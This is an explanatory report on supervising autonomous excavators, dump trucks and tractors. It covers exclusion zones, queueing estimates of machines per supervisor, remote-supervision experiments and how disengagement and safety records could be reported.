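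Since 2023, three controllers have run 14 of these machines from a room in Odawara, south-west of Tokyo, according to *自動化施工システムA4CSEL®による DXソリューション* (出石 and 浜本, 2024). Work continues day and night in shifts, and the article doesn't make clear how many controllers work at once. If all three do, each has almost five machines on average. *CSGダムにおける自動ダンプトラックを用いた材料運搬システム* (鹿島建設, 2025), Kajima's entry for an industry award, reports up to seven trucks per controller.

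These ratios depend on how Kajima organizes the work. Its engineers break each job into small, repeatable movements, and a computer schedules them as if the dam were a factory. In one case, the scheduler took about ten minutes to plan 12 hours of work for some 30 machines and 1,500 tasks. A controller therefore supervises a plan, and the software reports any machine that falls behind it. The machines correct small errors themselves, such as a load that a truck dropped slightly out of place.

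Automation also lets the trucks reverse for up to 600 metres from the loading point to the bulldozers, which human drivers would find very hard. Reversing saves the trucks from turning round on the way. Another function keeps the trucks from hitting each other.

Irregular work still needs an operator. Trimming the slopes at the edge of the dam doesn't repeat regularly enough to schedule, so an operator does it by driving a backhoe remotely from the Odawara control room. 石川, 高木 and colleagues (2024) report in *CSG ダムにおける自動ダンプトラックを用いた材料運搬システム* that automated machines have covered up to 98% of a layer's area. That figure is a maximum, and it measures area rather than time, so the remaining 2% may still take up much of an operator's day.

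In May 2023 the site placed 281,000 cubic metres of material, a Japanese record for one month. The figure shows that automated machines can keep up with a very large project, but not how much they contributed to the record, because the mixing plant and conveyor belts also determine how much material reaches the dam.

Kajima's smaller project near Sendai is closer to an ordinary building site. There, one employee of an earthmoving subcontractor controlled an automated bldozer and an automated roller from Odawara, and also directed four trucks with drivers. The drivers could look out for trouble, so the ratio of six vehicles to one person is not directly comparable to the similar ratio at the dam.

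Another Japanese system, Taisei's T-iCraft, coordinates loading, hauling and spreading with nobody aboard any machine. Its entry for the same award, published by the Japanese construction-machinery association (JCMA, 2026), describes a clearly separated work area and several layers of safety measures. Removing the truck drivers makes that separation simpler because nobody has to enter the area to collect a load.

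### Deere's quarry truck

Quarry haulage is more like Kajima's trucking than Bedrock's digging, because the truck repeats a known route. Deere showed an autonomous version of its 460 P-Tier articulated truck in January 2025. It has 12 cameras and carries more than 92,000 pounds (about 42 tonnes). Vision Systems Design reports that a person uses the same app as Deere's farmers to mark the loading zone, the dumping zone and the route between them.

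A supervisor could monitor Deere's autonomous dump truck from an operations centre and control it if necessary, according to Fleet Maintenance's *Deere reveals autonomous dump truck retrofit kit* (2025). Deere was still testing the system and did not say when it would go on sale. Construction Equipment's *Deere Unveils Autonomous Articulated Dump Truck* calls the truck a development model and describes it simulating quarry work in a bare Californian field. The field is useful for testing driving, but it has no loader operator who might misplace a load and no queue of other trucks.

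| Arrangement | Person in charge | Published staffing | Published output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedrock, Arizona | Human supervisor | Not given | More than 65,000 cubic yards |
| Bedrock, Texas and Nevada | Site manager, with remote help | Planned team size, but no machine count | Project totals only |
| Gravis and KIBAG, Tuggen | Technical supervisor | One machine | Promised gains of 20% to 30% |
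| Kajima, Naruse Dam | Controllers in Odawara | Three controllers for 14 machines, in shifts | 281,000 cubic metres in the record month, for the whole site |
| Kajima, Sendai | One controller in Odawara | Two automated machines and four driven trucks | Not given |
| Deere quarry truck | Supervisor in an operations centre | Not given | None; under test in January 2025 |

### Keeping people out

An exclusion zone is an area people must stay out of while a machine works there alone. The idea predates autonomous machines. Britain's Health and Safety Executive also advises sites to put up barriers that keep people away from excavators with operators aboard.

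A geofence, like the boundary of a tillage field, only keeps the machine inside a set area. EU-OSHA, the European Union's workplace-safety agency, describes a trenching excavator that has other safeguards too. A trained operator sets the geofence and can also put digital safety barriers around the machine and emergency stops around the site. A person still has to start the excavator and the digging, and can switch to remote control at any time.

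A zone also needs access control, a procedure for anyone who needs to enter. A surveyor might ask the controller for entry, wait until the machines have stopped, do the job and report back before the machines restart. The last step is the weak point, because if two surveyors went in and only one reports back, the controller has to know that the other is still inside.

The main international standard for these machines is ISO 17757:2019, *Earth-moving machinery and mining*. It sets safety requirements for autonomous and semi-autonomous machines and for related systems, including positioning, terrain maps, perception, communications and supervision. Like ISO's farm-machinery standard, it uses the term "autonomous operating zone", and it treats control of access to the zone as part of the safety system. A risk assessment determines what each site needs. A separate standard, ISO 15817, covers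 remote control, so a site where control-room staff supervise bulldozers and also drive a backhoe remotely has to consider both.

Japanese practice relies mainly on separating people from machines. Kajima's controllers sit outside the work area, and 出石 and 浜本 wrote in 2024 that the company drew up its own site rules because no law or manual covered automated construction. The machines at Naruse can also detect people and obstacles, stop, and restart automatically, according to Kajima, Maeda, Takenaka Civil Engineering Joint Venture's *A4CSEL*. Detection supplements separation there, whereas Bedrock's sites have to rely more on detection alone.

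### Whether a stop can replace a barrier

Bedrock has a reasonable case for its approach. Barriers get in the way on a site where the digging moves every day, and crews may shift them or walk around them. Some vehicles also have to come close to the machine, such as dump trucks that need loading and the water trucks Peterson mentioned. Sofman's point about the 360-degree view is also fair, since an operator in a cab has blind spots.

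In a sense, a machine that stops for people also has an exclusion zone, which software enforces and which moves with the machine. Its size depends on how fast the machine can stop. Suppose an excavator takes 1.5 seconds to stop from the moment a person comes into view. Someone walking at 1.4 metres a second covers 2.1 metres in that time, so the excavator has to react when the person is at least that far outside the bucket's reach. For someone running at 4 metres a second, the margin is 6 metres.

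This zone fails whenever detection fails, which can happen when a worker is kneeling in a trench or standing behind a heap of soil that the excavator made ten minutes earlier. Trucks are particularly difficult because the software has to let them inside the bucket's reach. If a driver climbs down to look at a tyre, there is a person on foot beside an object that the machine is allowed to approach.

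A barrier also reduces how often the software has to detect a person. Suppose people come near an excavator 40 times a day and the software misses one approach in 100,000. Each excavator would have one miss every 2,500 working days, and a fleet of 100 would have one every 25 days. If a rule cut approaches to one every ten days per excavator, the same fleet would have one miss every 10,000 working days, or about 40 years. Most misses would injure nobody, since the bucket would also have to be swinging toward the person, but keeping people away would still make misses 400 times rarer with the same software.

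Removing the rule might even increase the number of approaches. Workers who have seen an excavator stop for them many times will probably walk closer to it and take less care. They could at least catch an operator's eye before stepping forward, but if the cab is empty, they would need a clear signal that the machine has detected them and will stay still.

So the rule should stay for people on foot, with detection as a backup in case somebody breaks it. Vehicles that have to come close can be exempt, provided their drivers stay inside and the excavator stops if one gets out. A company that wants to relax the rule further should first publish how often its machines detect people late or not at all, with separate figures for people in trenches, behind soil heaps and beside trucks.

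## How many machines one person can supervise, and how well

A driverless machine saves labour only if its supervisor can look after several machines, or do other work between calls. Robotics researchers use two periods to estimate how many machines one person could supervise. Neglect time is how long a machine works before it needs a person, and interaction time is how long that person then spends getting it back to work.

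### The simple estimate

Suppose a tractor works for 60 minutes and then needs five minutes of help. During those 60 minutes, the supervisor can give five minutes each to 12 other tractors before the original one is due to stop again. That makes 13 tractors:

machines per person = neglect time / interaction time + 1

These figures are illustrative, not measurements of a real tractor. If the supervisor also has to drive 20 minutes to the field, help takes 25 minutes and the number of machines one person can supervise falls to 3.4. If the drive back takes another 20 minutes, the number falls to 2.3.

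Many stops don't need a visit. If one in five does, and the supervisor clears the rest remotely in five minutes each, the average stop takes nine minutes (ignoring the drive back) and one person can supervise 7.7 machines. Deere's remote reviewers took 23 seconds per stop. At that rate, one reviewer could cover about 157 tractors, or a third as many if three people look at every stop.

The number of machines one person can supervise depends only on the ratio of the time between stops to the time each stop takes, so halving the time per stop helps as much as doubling the time between stops. Tener and Lanir (2025), in *Guiding, not Driving*, try to shorten the help that driverless cars need. In their design, a remote operator mostly taps commands such as "bypass from left" on a tablet, and the car steers itself. They argue that this is quicker than driving the car remotely. They tested whether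 14 experienced remote operators could use and would accept a prototype, so the study doesn't show how much time the commands save.

Tener and Lanir also point out that a remote helper usually joins without knowing what led up to the stop. Interaction time should include the time spent working that out, as well as planned jobs such as moving a tractor to the next field. If each tractor works for two hours between moves and then needs a driver for 25 minutes, one person can supervise at most 5.8 tractors, even if none of them ever stops for an obstacle.

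Neglect time is hard to measure because a machine can need help without stopping. A tractor pulling a 10-metre cultivator at 10 km/h covers 10 hectares (25 acres) an hour. If the cultivator clogs and nobody notices for 20 minutes, more than three hectares must be cultivated again. The neglect time should end when the cultivator clogs, but anyone measuring it from a log of stops would count those 20 minutes as successful work.

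### When several machines stop at once

The simple estimate works only if the machines take turns to stop. In practice two may stop together, and one then has to wait.

Engineers have a standard model for how many machines one person can supervise, originally developed for factory machines with one repairer. Each machine runs for a random time, then stops and joins a queue for the repairer, who deals with one machine at a time. Running times and repair times both follow exponential distributions, so a machine is as likely to stop in the next minute whether it has been running for two minutes or two hours, and many repairs are short while a few are long.

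Let N be the number of machines and r the interaction time divided by the neglect time. The probability that every machine is running, so that the supervisor has nothing to do, is

P₀ = 1 / Σ [N! / (N − k)!] rᵏ, with k running from 0 to N

Each term in the sum is the relative weight of having k machines stopped. The supervisor is busy for a share 1 − P₀ of the time, and the average number of machines running is (1 − P₀)/r.

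Suppose one person supervises five tractors, and each works for an average of 60 minutes before it needs an average of five minutes of help. The ratio of help time to work time, r, is then 1/12, and the probability that no tractor needs help, P₀, is about 0.63. On average, about 4.5 tractors are running. If help takes 25 minutes, the average falls to 2.25.

| Five tractors, one supervisor | Help takes 5 minutes | Help takes 25 minutes |
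|---|---|---|
| Share of time the supervisor is busy | 37% | 94% |
| Average wait before help starts | 2 minutes | 48 minutes |
| Average number of tractors running | 4.5 | 2.25 |

In the right-hand column, a tractor waits for the supervisor longer than the supervisor spends on it, including the drive. Extra tractors then add little work. With three tractors, an average of 1.76 would be running, so the fourth and fifth together add about half a tractor's work.

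In the model, 13 tractors are also too many for one person, even when each stop needs only five minutes of help. If no tractor had to wait for help, 12 of the 13 would be running at any time. With random stops, an average of 10.1 are running, and the thirteenth tractor adds only about half a tractor's work.

The model assumes a supervisor who has no other job and starts helping as soon as they are free, so it can overestimate running time. A farmer driving another machine may want to finish the pass first. If that delays the start by five minutes on average, a single tractor with five-minute stops runs 86% of the time instead of 92%.

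It also assumes that the tractors stop independently of one another. Rain, a cloud of dust or a lost positioning signal could stop all five together. If each stop took five minutes to resolve, the last tractor would wait 20 minutes, and the group would lose 75 tractor-minutes, three times as much as from five well-spaced stops. At 25 minutes each, the group would lose more than six hours. These losses occur only if each tractor needs separate attention. If the tractors are in the same field, one drive is enough to reach them all, and if the cause is a shared base station, one repair may restart them all.

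The order in which a supervisor handles stops also affects how long machines stand idle. Suppose two tractors stop at the same time, one needing a two-minute check on a screen and the other a 25-minute visit. Their combined idle time is 52 minutes if the supervisor makes the visit first, but 29 minutes if the supervisor does the screen check first.

### Five tractors in the sugarcane

U.S. Sugar has five driverless tractors in Florida that prepare and cultivate land for sugarcane. They are a real case of the five-to-one arrangement, or close to it. U.S. Sugar's *Autonomous Farming Powers the Future of American Sugar* says only that one person will oversee "multiple vehicles at once", so the ratio could be lower than five to one.

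The possible saving is large. At 40 hours a week each, filling one seat around the clock takes just over four people, and filling five tractor seats takes 21. The company would still need people to refuel the tractors, move them and deal with whatever the supervisor can't fix from a screen. Power Progress reports that the company expects to extend the system across all 255,000 acres (about 103,000 hectares) of its farmland over the next decade. Tractors spread over an area that size could be a long drive apart, in which case it would make sense for one person to answer calls while another drives out to the tractors.

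Florida Trend's *future farming* (2026) describes two features that affect how often the tractors need a person's attention. Drones photograph the cane fields from about 400 feet (120 metres), and software joins the images into a map of roads, ditches and other hazards, which should lengthen neglect time by reducing surprises. The tractors exchange signals with a base station by satellite, with a mobile network as backup, and if both fail, a person can flip a red switch in the cab and drive. This fallback is sensible for one tractor, but a failure across the whole fleet would require five drivers at once.

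U.S. Sugar spent 18 months developing and testing the system before the launch. Outsiders can't tell whether its supervisor is closer to the left or right column of the table without the company's figures for how often the tractors stop and for how long. The next section covers other farms' measurements of running time, along with the safety record.

### What a remote supervisor sees and hears

The arithmetic is based on a supervisor who notices every call for help and always responds correctly. Danny Mann's group at the University of Manitoba has spent years testing whether people can do this when supervising farm machines.

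A driver in the cab watches much more than the ground ahead, and also listens to the machine. Edet and Mann (2020), in *Visual Information Requirements for Remotely Supervised Autonomous Agricultural Machines*, observed a sprayer operator who looked at nine separate zones and spent only 39% of the viewing time on the zone ahead of the sprayer. Ezeagba (2025), in *Assessment of Warning Modalities for Remotely Supervised Autonomous Agricultural Machines*, gives the example of a thresher, whose sound changes when too much crop goes in. A remote supervisor loses this information unless engineers provide it through cameras, indicators and warnings.

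Nunoo (2025), in *Assessment of Interface for Remote Supervision of Autonomous Agricultural Machines*, tested whether video helps people supervise a machine remotely. A lawn tractor pulled a small sprayer across a university lawn while cameras filmed both booms, the arms that carry the nozzles. Nunoo staged faults such as blocked nozzles, a boom at the wrong height and a low tank. Twenty people, none with farming experience, then supervised the recorded sprayer from a desk. Each did two ten-minute trials, one with the boom videos and one without, with eight faults in each. When a fault occurred, an indicator turned red, and the participant had to click and choose the right fault from a list.

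Participants in Nunoo's study identified 94% of the faults with the boom videos (10 errors in 160) and 79% without them (34 errors in 160). They took about three seconds to respond either way. Nunoo concludes that video also made responses faster, but the measurements show no such gain.

Ezeagba's participants sat in a tractor cab in a laboratory and searched the internet for answers to farming questions on an upper screen while a simulated sprayer ran on a lower one. The search task is realistic because a farmer with a driverless tractor is likely to be busy with another job. In one experiment, 25 people received the same on-screen warning, sometimes with a sound and sometimes with a vibration at the wrist, and had to press a button when they noticed it. Some trials were quiet, and others had the recorded noise of a combine.

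Responses were faster for the screen with vibration, averaging 2.46 seconds against 2.50. The difference was statistically significant in the quiet cab, but a tractor at 12 mph (19 km/h) travels only about 20 cm in the extra 0.04 seconds. In a later experiment, 25 people without farming experience responded faster with sound, at 5.3 seconds against 6.0, while five farmers showed no clear difference. An earlier Manitoba thesis, *Design of an interface for remotely supervised autonomous agricultural sprayers*, had favoured vibration for supervisors who can hear tractor noise. These results don't settle which combination is best, and the choice probably matters less than whether the supervisor is wearing the wristband or has turned the sound off.

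| Experiment | People | What varied | Correct answers | Average response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ezeagba: noticing a warning | 25, of whom 14 had farming experience | Screen with vibration, or with sound | Not applicable | About 2.5 seconds for both |
| Ezeagba: understanding it | 25 others, 11 with farming experience | Screen, sound or vibration alone | 97%, 87% and 76% | Not a measure in this test |
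| Ezeagba: judging urgency | 25 others, 9 with farming experience | Screen, sound or vibration alone | 89%, 62% and 50% | Fastest with the screen |
| Ezeagba: noticing and understanding | 25 without farming experience and 5 farmers | Screen with vibration, or with sound | 84% to 90% | 5.0 to 6.0 seconds |
| Nunoo: finding the fault | 20 without farming experience | With or without boom videos | 94% and 79% | About 3 seconds for both |

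Sound and vibration alone gave poor results because they relied on Morse code, which few people can read, especially from vibrations on the wrist. The code spelled out the same letters that appeared in colour on the screen to stand for the nozzle, boom or tank. The experiments therefore show that this code was hard to learn in a short training session, not that sound is bad at getting attention.

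In the last of Ezeagba's experiments, people took at least five seconds on average to acknowledge a warning and another 4.6 seconds or more to work out what it meant. These times confirm that a supervisor can't be responsible for the tractor's emergency stops, because at top speed they would have to act within about 3.3 seconds.

A few seconds hardly matter for a tractor that has already stopped, so the error rates are more important. Participants misjudged some warnings even with the best display, but most of them were young and had never run a sprayer. Experienced farmers might do better because they know what a blocked nozzle looks like. The last experiment included only five, so Ezeagba rightly treats their results as preliminary.

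### Knowing when to step in

Experience may also affect when a person decides to help. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, had 27 people watch a simulated tracked robot explore four tunnels. In each tunnel the robot eventually ran into trouble, such as getting stuck against a wall or choosing to return to areas it had already explored. The participant could step in once, by marking a point on the map for the robot to drive to. The researchers then continued the simulation to measure how much more of the tunnel the robot explored.

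The 11 novices stepped in earliest, often as soon as the robot paused. The 11 intermediate and five experienced participants gave it more time to recover on its own, and after their help it covered more ground than it did alone. The novices' help made no significant difference overall and sometimes made things worse. The robot often recovered from a pause without intervention, and in one tunnel it did better alone than with human help.

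The novices didn't know they were doing badly. Among the 19 people who rated their confidence out of ten, novices averaged 7.0 and experienced participants 6.8. The intermediate group, who performed far better than the novices, averaged 4.2.

These differences are less certain than the statistics suggest. Each person completed four tunnels, and the analysis appears to treat the 108 results as if they came from 108 people. With only five experienced participants, one or two unusual people could have shifted the group's average. The direction of the differences is still plausible. *Tele-Traversability*, a survey of remotely driven robots by Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), also describes novices as more cautious and more dependent on explicit feedback.

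The tunnel study applies only partly to Deere's tillage tractor, which stops for an obstacle by itself and sends a request, so its supervisor rarely has to decide whether to interrupt. The study is more relevant to an excavator that keeps trying to dig through rock, or a tractor whose work is slowly getting worse. In those cases the supervisor has to decide when to step in, and doing so too early adds interaction time for machines that would have recovered without help.

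### Learning to drive from a distance

A few remote staff, such as those at Carbon Robotics' control centre, also drive machines past obstacles. The closest evidence on how people learn to do this is *Learning from Disengagements* (Hans and Adamy, 2025), a study of 25 trainees who drove cars around Las Vegas from an office. A safety driver sat in each car and took over when the trainee made a mistake. Hans works for Vay, which built the remote-driving system.

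In 14,292 km, the safety drivers took over 183 times because of trainees' errors, or about once every 78 km. The rate fell steeply during each trainee's first 400 km and then levelled off. At the trainees' average speeds, 400 km is about 20 hours of driving.

Trainees with less than 200 km of experience braked too late for a sign or light about once every 165 km at speeds of 6 mph (10 km/h) or more. In nearly all these cases they had seen the sign and called it out, so the difficulty was in judging speed and distance on a screen. Driving slowly was difficult too, and 61% of the errors involving other road users or obstacles happened below 6 mph, often at junctions.

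Some of the improvement may come from changes in who was driving. All 25 trainees contributed to the first 200 km, but only 18 to the next stage and 16 to the last. If the weaker ones left early, the error rate would have fallen even if nobody had learned anything. Hans and Adamy also can't say how many of the 183 errors would have led to an accident, because the safety driver always stepped in.

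A remote driver who steers a tractor round an irrigation pipe may travel only a few dozen metres, so building up 400 km from real calls would take years. The 400 km figure shouldn't be applied to tractors, which handle differently and pull wide implements. Remote tractor drivers probably still need to practise braking and turning by video before working alone, but farmers who only approve detours and reviewers who only look at pictures don't.

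### Long quiet shifts

Ezeagba cites earlier Manitoba work for the claim that people who supervise a task rather than do it tend to be less aware of the situation, monitor less efficiently and become worse at taking over. The Manitoba experiments weren't designed to measure this decline. Nunoo's participants saw a fault every 75 seconds for ten minutes. A supervisor whose tractor needs help once an hour may have to stay ready all evening for a handful of calls, and attention to rare events tends to fade during a long watch.

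The usual remedy is to have the machine alert the supervisor when it needs help, so that nobody has to watch it continuously. Most participants in the tunnel study preferred this, especially novices. Bahodi, van Berkel and colleagues note earlier evidence that timely warnings help people monitor several robots, although researchers hadn't examined how such warnings change the way people watch. A supervisor who trusts the alerts may stop looking at anything else and so miss problems the machine fails to detect.

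Tener and Lanir suggest that a control centre could track its staff's alertness with physiological measurements and consider it when assigning the next call. This proposal is for a large centre and would not help a farmer working alone at midnight. A simpler option is a scheduled check. If the supervisor looked at each of five tractors for 30 seconds every 20 minutes, the checks would take seven and a half minutes an hour, or an eighth of the supervisor's time. They would limit how long a clogged cultivator could go unnoticed. None of these experiments tested such a routine.

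### Trusting the machine too much

False stops lead reviewers to expect more false stops. In the earlier example, 36 of every 37 stops were false, so a reviewer who cleared every stop without looking would be right 97% of the time. The reviewer would also feel competent, because mistakes would be rare and some would have no visible result.

One response is to give supervisors better information. In Nunoo's experiment, boom videos made people more accurate, and 75% of the participants also felt more confident. *The importance of real-time visual information for the remote supervision* (Panfilov and Mann, 2018) had similarly found that more than 75% of participants thought live video helped them understand the machine. But confidence is a poor measure of whether trust is justified, as the novices in the tunnels showed. Nunoo included some faults that appeared only on the indicators, to imitate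 a failed sensor. Separate results for those faults would have shown what people do when the indicators and the video disagree.

Interface rules help less than they seem to. Sabanto's software prevents a supervisor from restarting a tractor until the video is running, but it can't ensure that the supervisor studies the video. Mixing recorded stops with known answers into reviewers' ordinary work would be a stronger check. The employer could then measure each reviewer's error rate, and reviewers would see real obstacles often enough to keep expecting them. The test stops would have to stay separate from the commands that move real tractors. They would also take some of the reviewers' time, but at 23 seconds a stop, the extra work is acceptable.

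Too little trust also keeps machines idle. If a supervisor sends someone to check every shadow that stops a tractor, a five-minute stop becomes a 25-minute one, which halves the number of tractors running in a fleet of five.

### Too many alerts

Requests grow with the number of machines. In the 13-tractor example, the supervisor would get about ten an hour. If every tractor also sent four routine notices an hour about fuel, progress or signal strength, only about one alert in six would need action. People who get many alerts that need no action learn to ignore them.

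Ezeagba's third experiment tested how well people understand alerts ranked by urgency. The simulated sprayer had three levels of warning for each part, shown as coloured letters. For the tank, they ranged from a quarter full, when the supervisor should plan a refill within half an hour, to empty, when spraying should stop at once. Participants matched the letters to the right action 89% of the time. This was much better than with sound or vibration, but they still misjudged about one warning in nine straight after training.

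A reasonable design would use a sound or vibration to attract attention and plain words on the screen to explain what has happened and how soon it matters, so supervisors wouldn't have to remember that an orange N means a partly blocked nozzle. Routine notices could wait silently in a list. Video can also add to the load, and 75% of Nunoo's participants wanted to call it up when needed instead of having it on all the time.

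Tener and Lanir's control centre would also sort incoming requests by urgency and vehicle type before assigning them to the next suitable person. For farm machines, a concern about a moving tractor should normally come before a request from one stopped safely in stubble, however long the stopped tractor has waited. This order loses some working time, but the queue model measures only lost work and does not account for danger.

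### Keeping and teaching the skills

Supervisors who rarely drive will slowly get worse at it, yet they will be called on for the hard cases the software couldn't handle. Hans and Adamy measured how fast people learn remote driving, but not how fast they forget it after weeks without practice. The rate of forgetting would be more useful to know for a tractor supervisor, who may go from autumn to spring without taking over once.

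One way around the problem is to require less skill from the supervisor. A supervisor who taps "bypass from left" doesn't need a feel for how the tractor steers, but still has to know whether the ground on the left will support the tractor, which takes farming knowledge that the interface doesn't provide.

Another way is to keep people driving. The farmer in Kramer's account still drives the tractor into the field, sets the implement and tills the corners by hand, and so practises regularly. Full-time control-centre staff don't get that practice unless their employer arranges it. U.S. Sugar intends to keep all its current employees by training them for new roles, including work with the autonomous tractors. Former drivers should recognise trouble in a cane field sooner than somebody hired from outside, as long as they still spend some days in a cab. In ten years the company may have supervisors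 who never drove for a living and will need to learn driving separately.

For remote driving, the Las Vegas results support practising with a second person ready to take over. The trainees had completed a standard course but still made most of their mistakes in the early weeks on the road. They also differed a lot at the start, so an employer should let people work alone when their error rate is low enough rather than after a fixed number of hours. Hans and Adamy suggest simulator sessions built around typical errors, such as late braking and drifting wide in turns, but haven't tested whether such sessions help.

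Reviewers could learn mostly from recordings. In the earlier example of one real obstacle every ten days, a supervisor with one tractor would see about seven in a 70-day season. A trainee could review recordings of 20 real obstacles in an afternoon, mixed with shadows, birds and dust, and learn after each one whether their answer was right. The recordings should include partly hidden people and some scenes where the only correct answer is to send someone to look.

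## How often the machines need help, and what is known about their safety

The number of machines one person can supervise depends on how often they stop, but companies more often publish how many acres their machines cover. Acreage measures output rather than how long a machine can run without help, and neither figure measures injuries or damage. A tractor that stops for every shadow covers little ground but is unlikely to hurt anyone. If its engineers make it less sensitive, it covers more acres and runs longer between stops, but it may also fail to stop for a person in front of it.

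### Seven tractors in the upper Midwest

In 2024 RDO ran only Deere's own pilot machines. Zima told Kramer that their uptime was very low and that they stopped for many things they probably shouldn't have. Four customers ran the system in spring 2025, and three more joined in the autumn. The machines covered 13,000 acres that year and logged about 70 days in the autumn. Almost half of those days had at least five hours of autonomous running, and a few had more than 12.

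Zima described a seemingly large improvement since 2024 but gave no uptime figure for either year. His count of days is also ambiguous. If he meant tractor-days, each of the seven tractors worked for about ten days, and five hours is a useful evening's work for one tractor. If he meant calendar days and added up the whole fleet's hours, five hours is only 43 minutes per tractor. Tractor-days seems the likelier meaning, because he said the 12-hour days get through a lot of ground.

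Neither reading gives a disengagement rate, which is the number of stops divided by the hours worked. Zima didn't say how many times the tractors stopped, and he warned that the five hours might not be continuous. The acreage gives only a rough estimate of the total hours. At the rate Deere claimed in 2022 of 325 acres in 24 hours, 13,000 acres would take about 960 hours. The published results are consistent with 100 stops in that time, or one every nine hours or more, but also with 2,000 stops, or one every 29 minutes.

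The results also come from favourable conditions, because farmers could leave awkward corners outside the boundary and drive the tractor themselves on dusty days. Stops are likely to be more frequent on farms with wetter, smaller or more irregular fields.

Deere's own count was roughly 100 farms by November 2025. Hindman, its technology chief, told Reichenberger that he expected the system to be generally available within a "low single-digit" number of years. A month later, Porter told Iowa Agribusiness Radio Network that the system had helped farmers keep tillage ahead of the planter in spring and clear up behind the combine in autumn, but he didn't quantify either benefit.

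### A whole crop in Kentucky

Before the season, Quint Pottinger, the Kentucky farmer with the driverless planter, expected to plant 90% of his crop autonomously and finish in 19 days (Miller, 2026, *Autonomy Comes to Kentucky Farm*). Planting had taken 23 days with two 16-row planters and people driving. By September, he had planted the entire crop autonomously, according to Morgan. On a typical day, a text message woke the tractor's computer at about 5:30 a.m., Pottinger checked the cameras and started the tractor by six, and it planted until around midnight.

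The plan allowed 342 hours (19 days of 18 hours) to plant 2,000 acres. If the rows are 30 inches (76 cm) apart, an eight-row planter at 3.5 mph (5.6 km/h) covers about 8.5 acres an hour, so the planting itself would take about 236 hours. The other 106 hours would have to cover turns, seed refills, moves between fields, bad weather and any calls for help. Only a log could establish how much time went to each.

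Pottinger sometimes chose to cover less ground per hour. According to Strip-Till Farmer's *Autonomy Takes the Wheel*, the planter had trouble reaching the right seed depth at 3.5 mph, so he slowed it to 2.8 mph. The field took an hour and a half longer, but that didn't matter to him because the tractor worked through the night. The slower speed would look worse in a comparison of acres per hour.

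Morgan calls Pottinger the first American farmer to plant his entire crop autonomously. Strip-Till Farmer calls him the first in Kentucky and says he joined fewer than 50 farms nationwide, citing the state's agriculture department. Both accounts can be true if the other farms planted only part of their crops without a driver. Those numbers could soon be out of date, because Sabanto (2026), which supplied his kit, announced in July that it aimed to add hundreds of farms within 12 months. The company can meet that sales target without knowing how its tractors perform on each farm.

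### Long runs at a Canadian college

Olds College in Alberta has worked with OMNiPOWER, a driverless platform that can seed, spray or spread fertiliser. The college's *Reviewing OMNiPOWER's Second Season on the OCSmartFarm* reports 56 missions in 2021, covering 4,550 acres (1,840 hectares). The longest run without human help was five hours and 16 minutes, up from one hour and 17 minutes the year before.

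The longest run is a poor measure of whether the machine has improved, though it may well have. More missions mean more chances of an unusually good one, so the record can rise while the typical run stays the same. The median run, reported with the number of runs, would be less likely to rise by luck.

Olds College had the data for a better measure. Its equipment logged starts, stops, distance and fuel use twice a second, and staff considered unexpected stops some of the most informative events. Staff stayed within sight of the machine, so they could also see what caused a stop. One problem they identified was patchy mobile coverage, which a perception test would not detect.

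Olds College's *Research Gains Interest from Australia* reports that the college and its partner farms covered more than 20,000 acres autonomously in four years. The resulting peer-reviewed paper compares the platform with conventional machines for seeding, spraying and spreading. Olds College's *Researchers Break New Ground in Autonomous Agriculture* (2025) describes the paper's new measure, route efficiency. One of the paper's four co-authors works for the manufacturer CNH. The paper gives other researchers a method for comparing field performance, but efficiency does not measure the risk to people on foot.

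### What a useful record would count

A useful record would give the hours worked and list every stop with its cause, how it ended and the time lost. The figures below are an invented example for one tractor over 100 working hours.

| Cause | Stops | How each stop ended | Total time lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dust | 30 | The tractor restarted itself after a minute | 30 minutes |
| Shadow, bird or blowing debris | 20 | A remote reviewer cleared it in two minutes | 40 minutes |
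| Fixed object | 3 | The farmer approved a detour in five minutes | 15 minutes |
| Person or vehicle | 1 | Somebody went to the field, which took 45 minutes | 45 minutes |
| Clogged implement | 2 | Somebody went to the field, which took 40 minutes | 80 minutes |

This tractor stopped 56 times, about once every 107 minutes, but needed a visit only once every 33 hours. A company could truthfully advertise either figure. Visits accounted for 5% of the stops but 60% of the lost time. A software update that removed every dust stop would therefore more than halve the stop rate but save only half an hour.

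Near misses need a separate list because many don't show up as lost time. The list should include stops with very little distance to spare, stops that a person ordered because the machine had failed to react, and restarts that a reviewer approved by mistake. It should also include times when the machine passed a person without detecting them. To find those, someone has to check a sample of images from the hours when the machine did not stop.

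John Shutske, a farm-safety specialist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, made a similar case to a California advisory committee. In *Evidence of Safety in Autonomous and Highly-Automated Agricultural Machines*, he calls hours of operation a start, but also wants to know what situations the machine met and how its safety functions performed in each. He suggests pooling anonymous data by task and sensor type, for example from all tillage tractors with lidar. Pooling would help small manufacturers, whose fleets are too small to reveal rare failures, but it could hide one bad product among several good ones.

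### How California's car reports could mislead

For years California required companies testing self-driving cars to report their disengagements. The former rule, *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* in the California Code of Regulations, counted a deactivation of the autonomous mode if the technology failed or if safe operation required it. Whether the technology failed is a fairly factual question, but whether safety required a deactivation depends on someone's judgement of what would have happened otherwise, and two companies could judge the same event differently.

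The advocacy group Consumer Watchdog reported that Nuro, a self-driving company, had 244 disengagements in 157,561 miles in 2025, up from 103 in 210,544 miles the year before. The rate roughly tripled, from one every 2,044 miles to one every 646. The group said the data did not inspire confidence in a robotaxi that Nuro was developing with Uber and Lucid. That may be right, but the rate could also rise if a company moved to harder streets, tried new software or told its drivers to take over sooner, which would make testing safer.

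California has since changed its rules, adopting new ones in April 2026. According to Transport Topics' *California Advances New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations*, the revised rules replaced the annual reports with reports on failures of the driving system, monthly for driverless testing and quarterly for commercial deployment. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists system failures, immobilised vehicles, hard braking, miles travelled and more collision reports among the new measures.

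Those measures would suit tractors better than a single total. An immobilised vehicle is much like a tractor that stands in the field until somebody comes, and hard braking can indicate late detection. But there is even more pressure to avoid stops with tractors than with test cars, because the customer loses working time at each stop. If buyers compared machines by stop rate alone, manufacturers could compete by reducing their machines' safety margins.

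### Injury records that don't identify the machine

Road regulators at least collect data on both crashes and mileage, so they can compare the two. California DMV (2026) announced that test vehicles covered more than 9 million miles in the state in the year to November 2025. Companies must also report crashes to the federal government, and the California State Assembly put the number of those reports at 927 over 12 months. These two figures don't give a crash rate, because the mileage excludes commercial service and other states.

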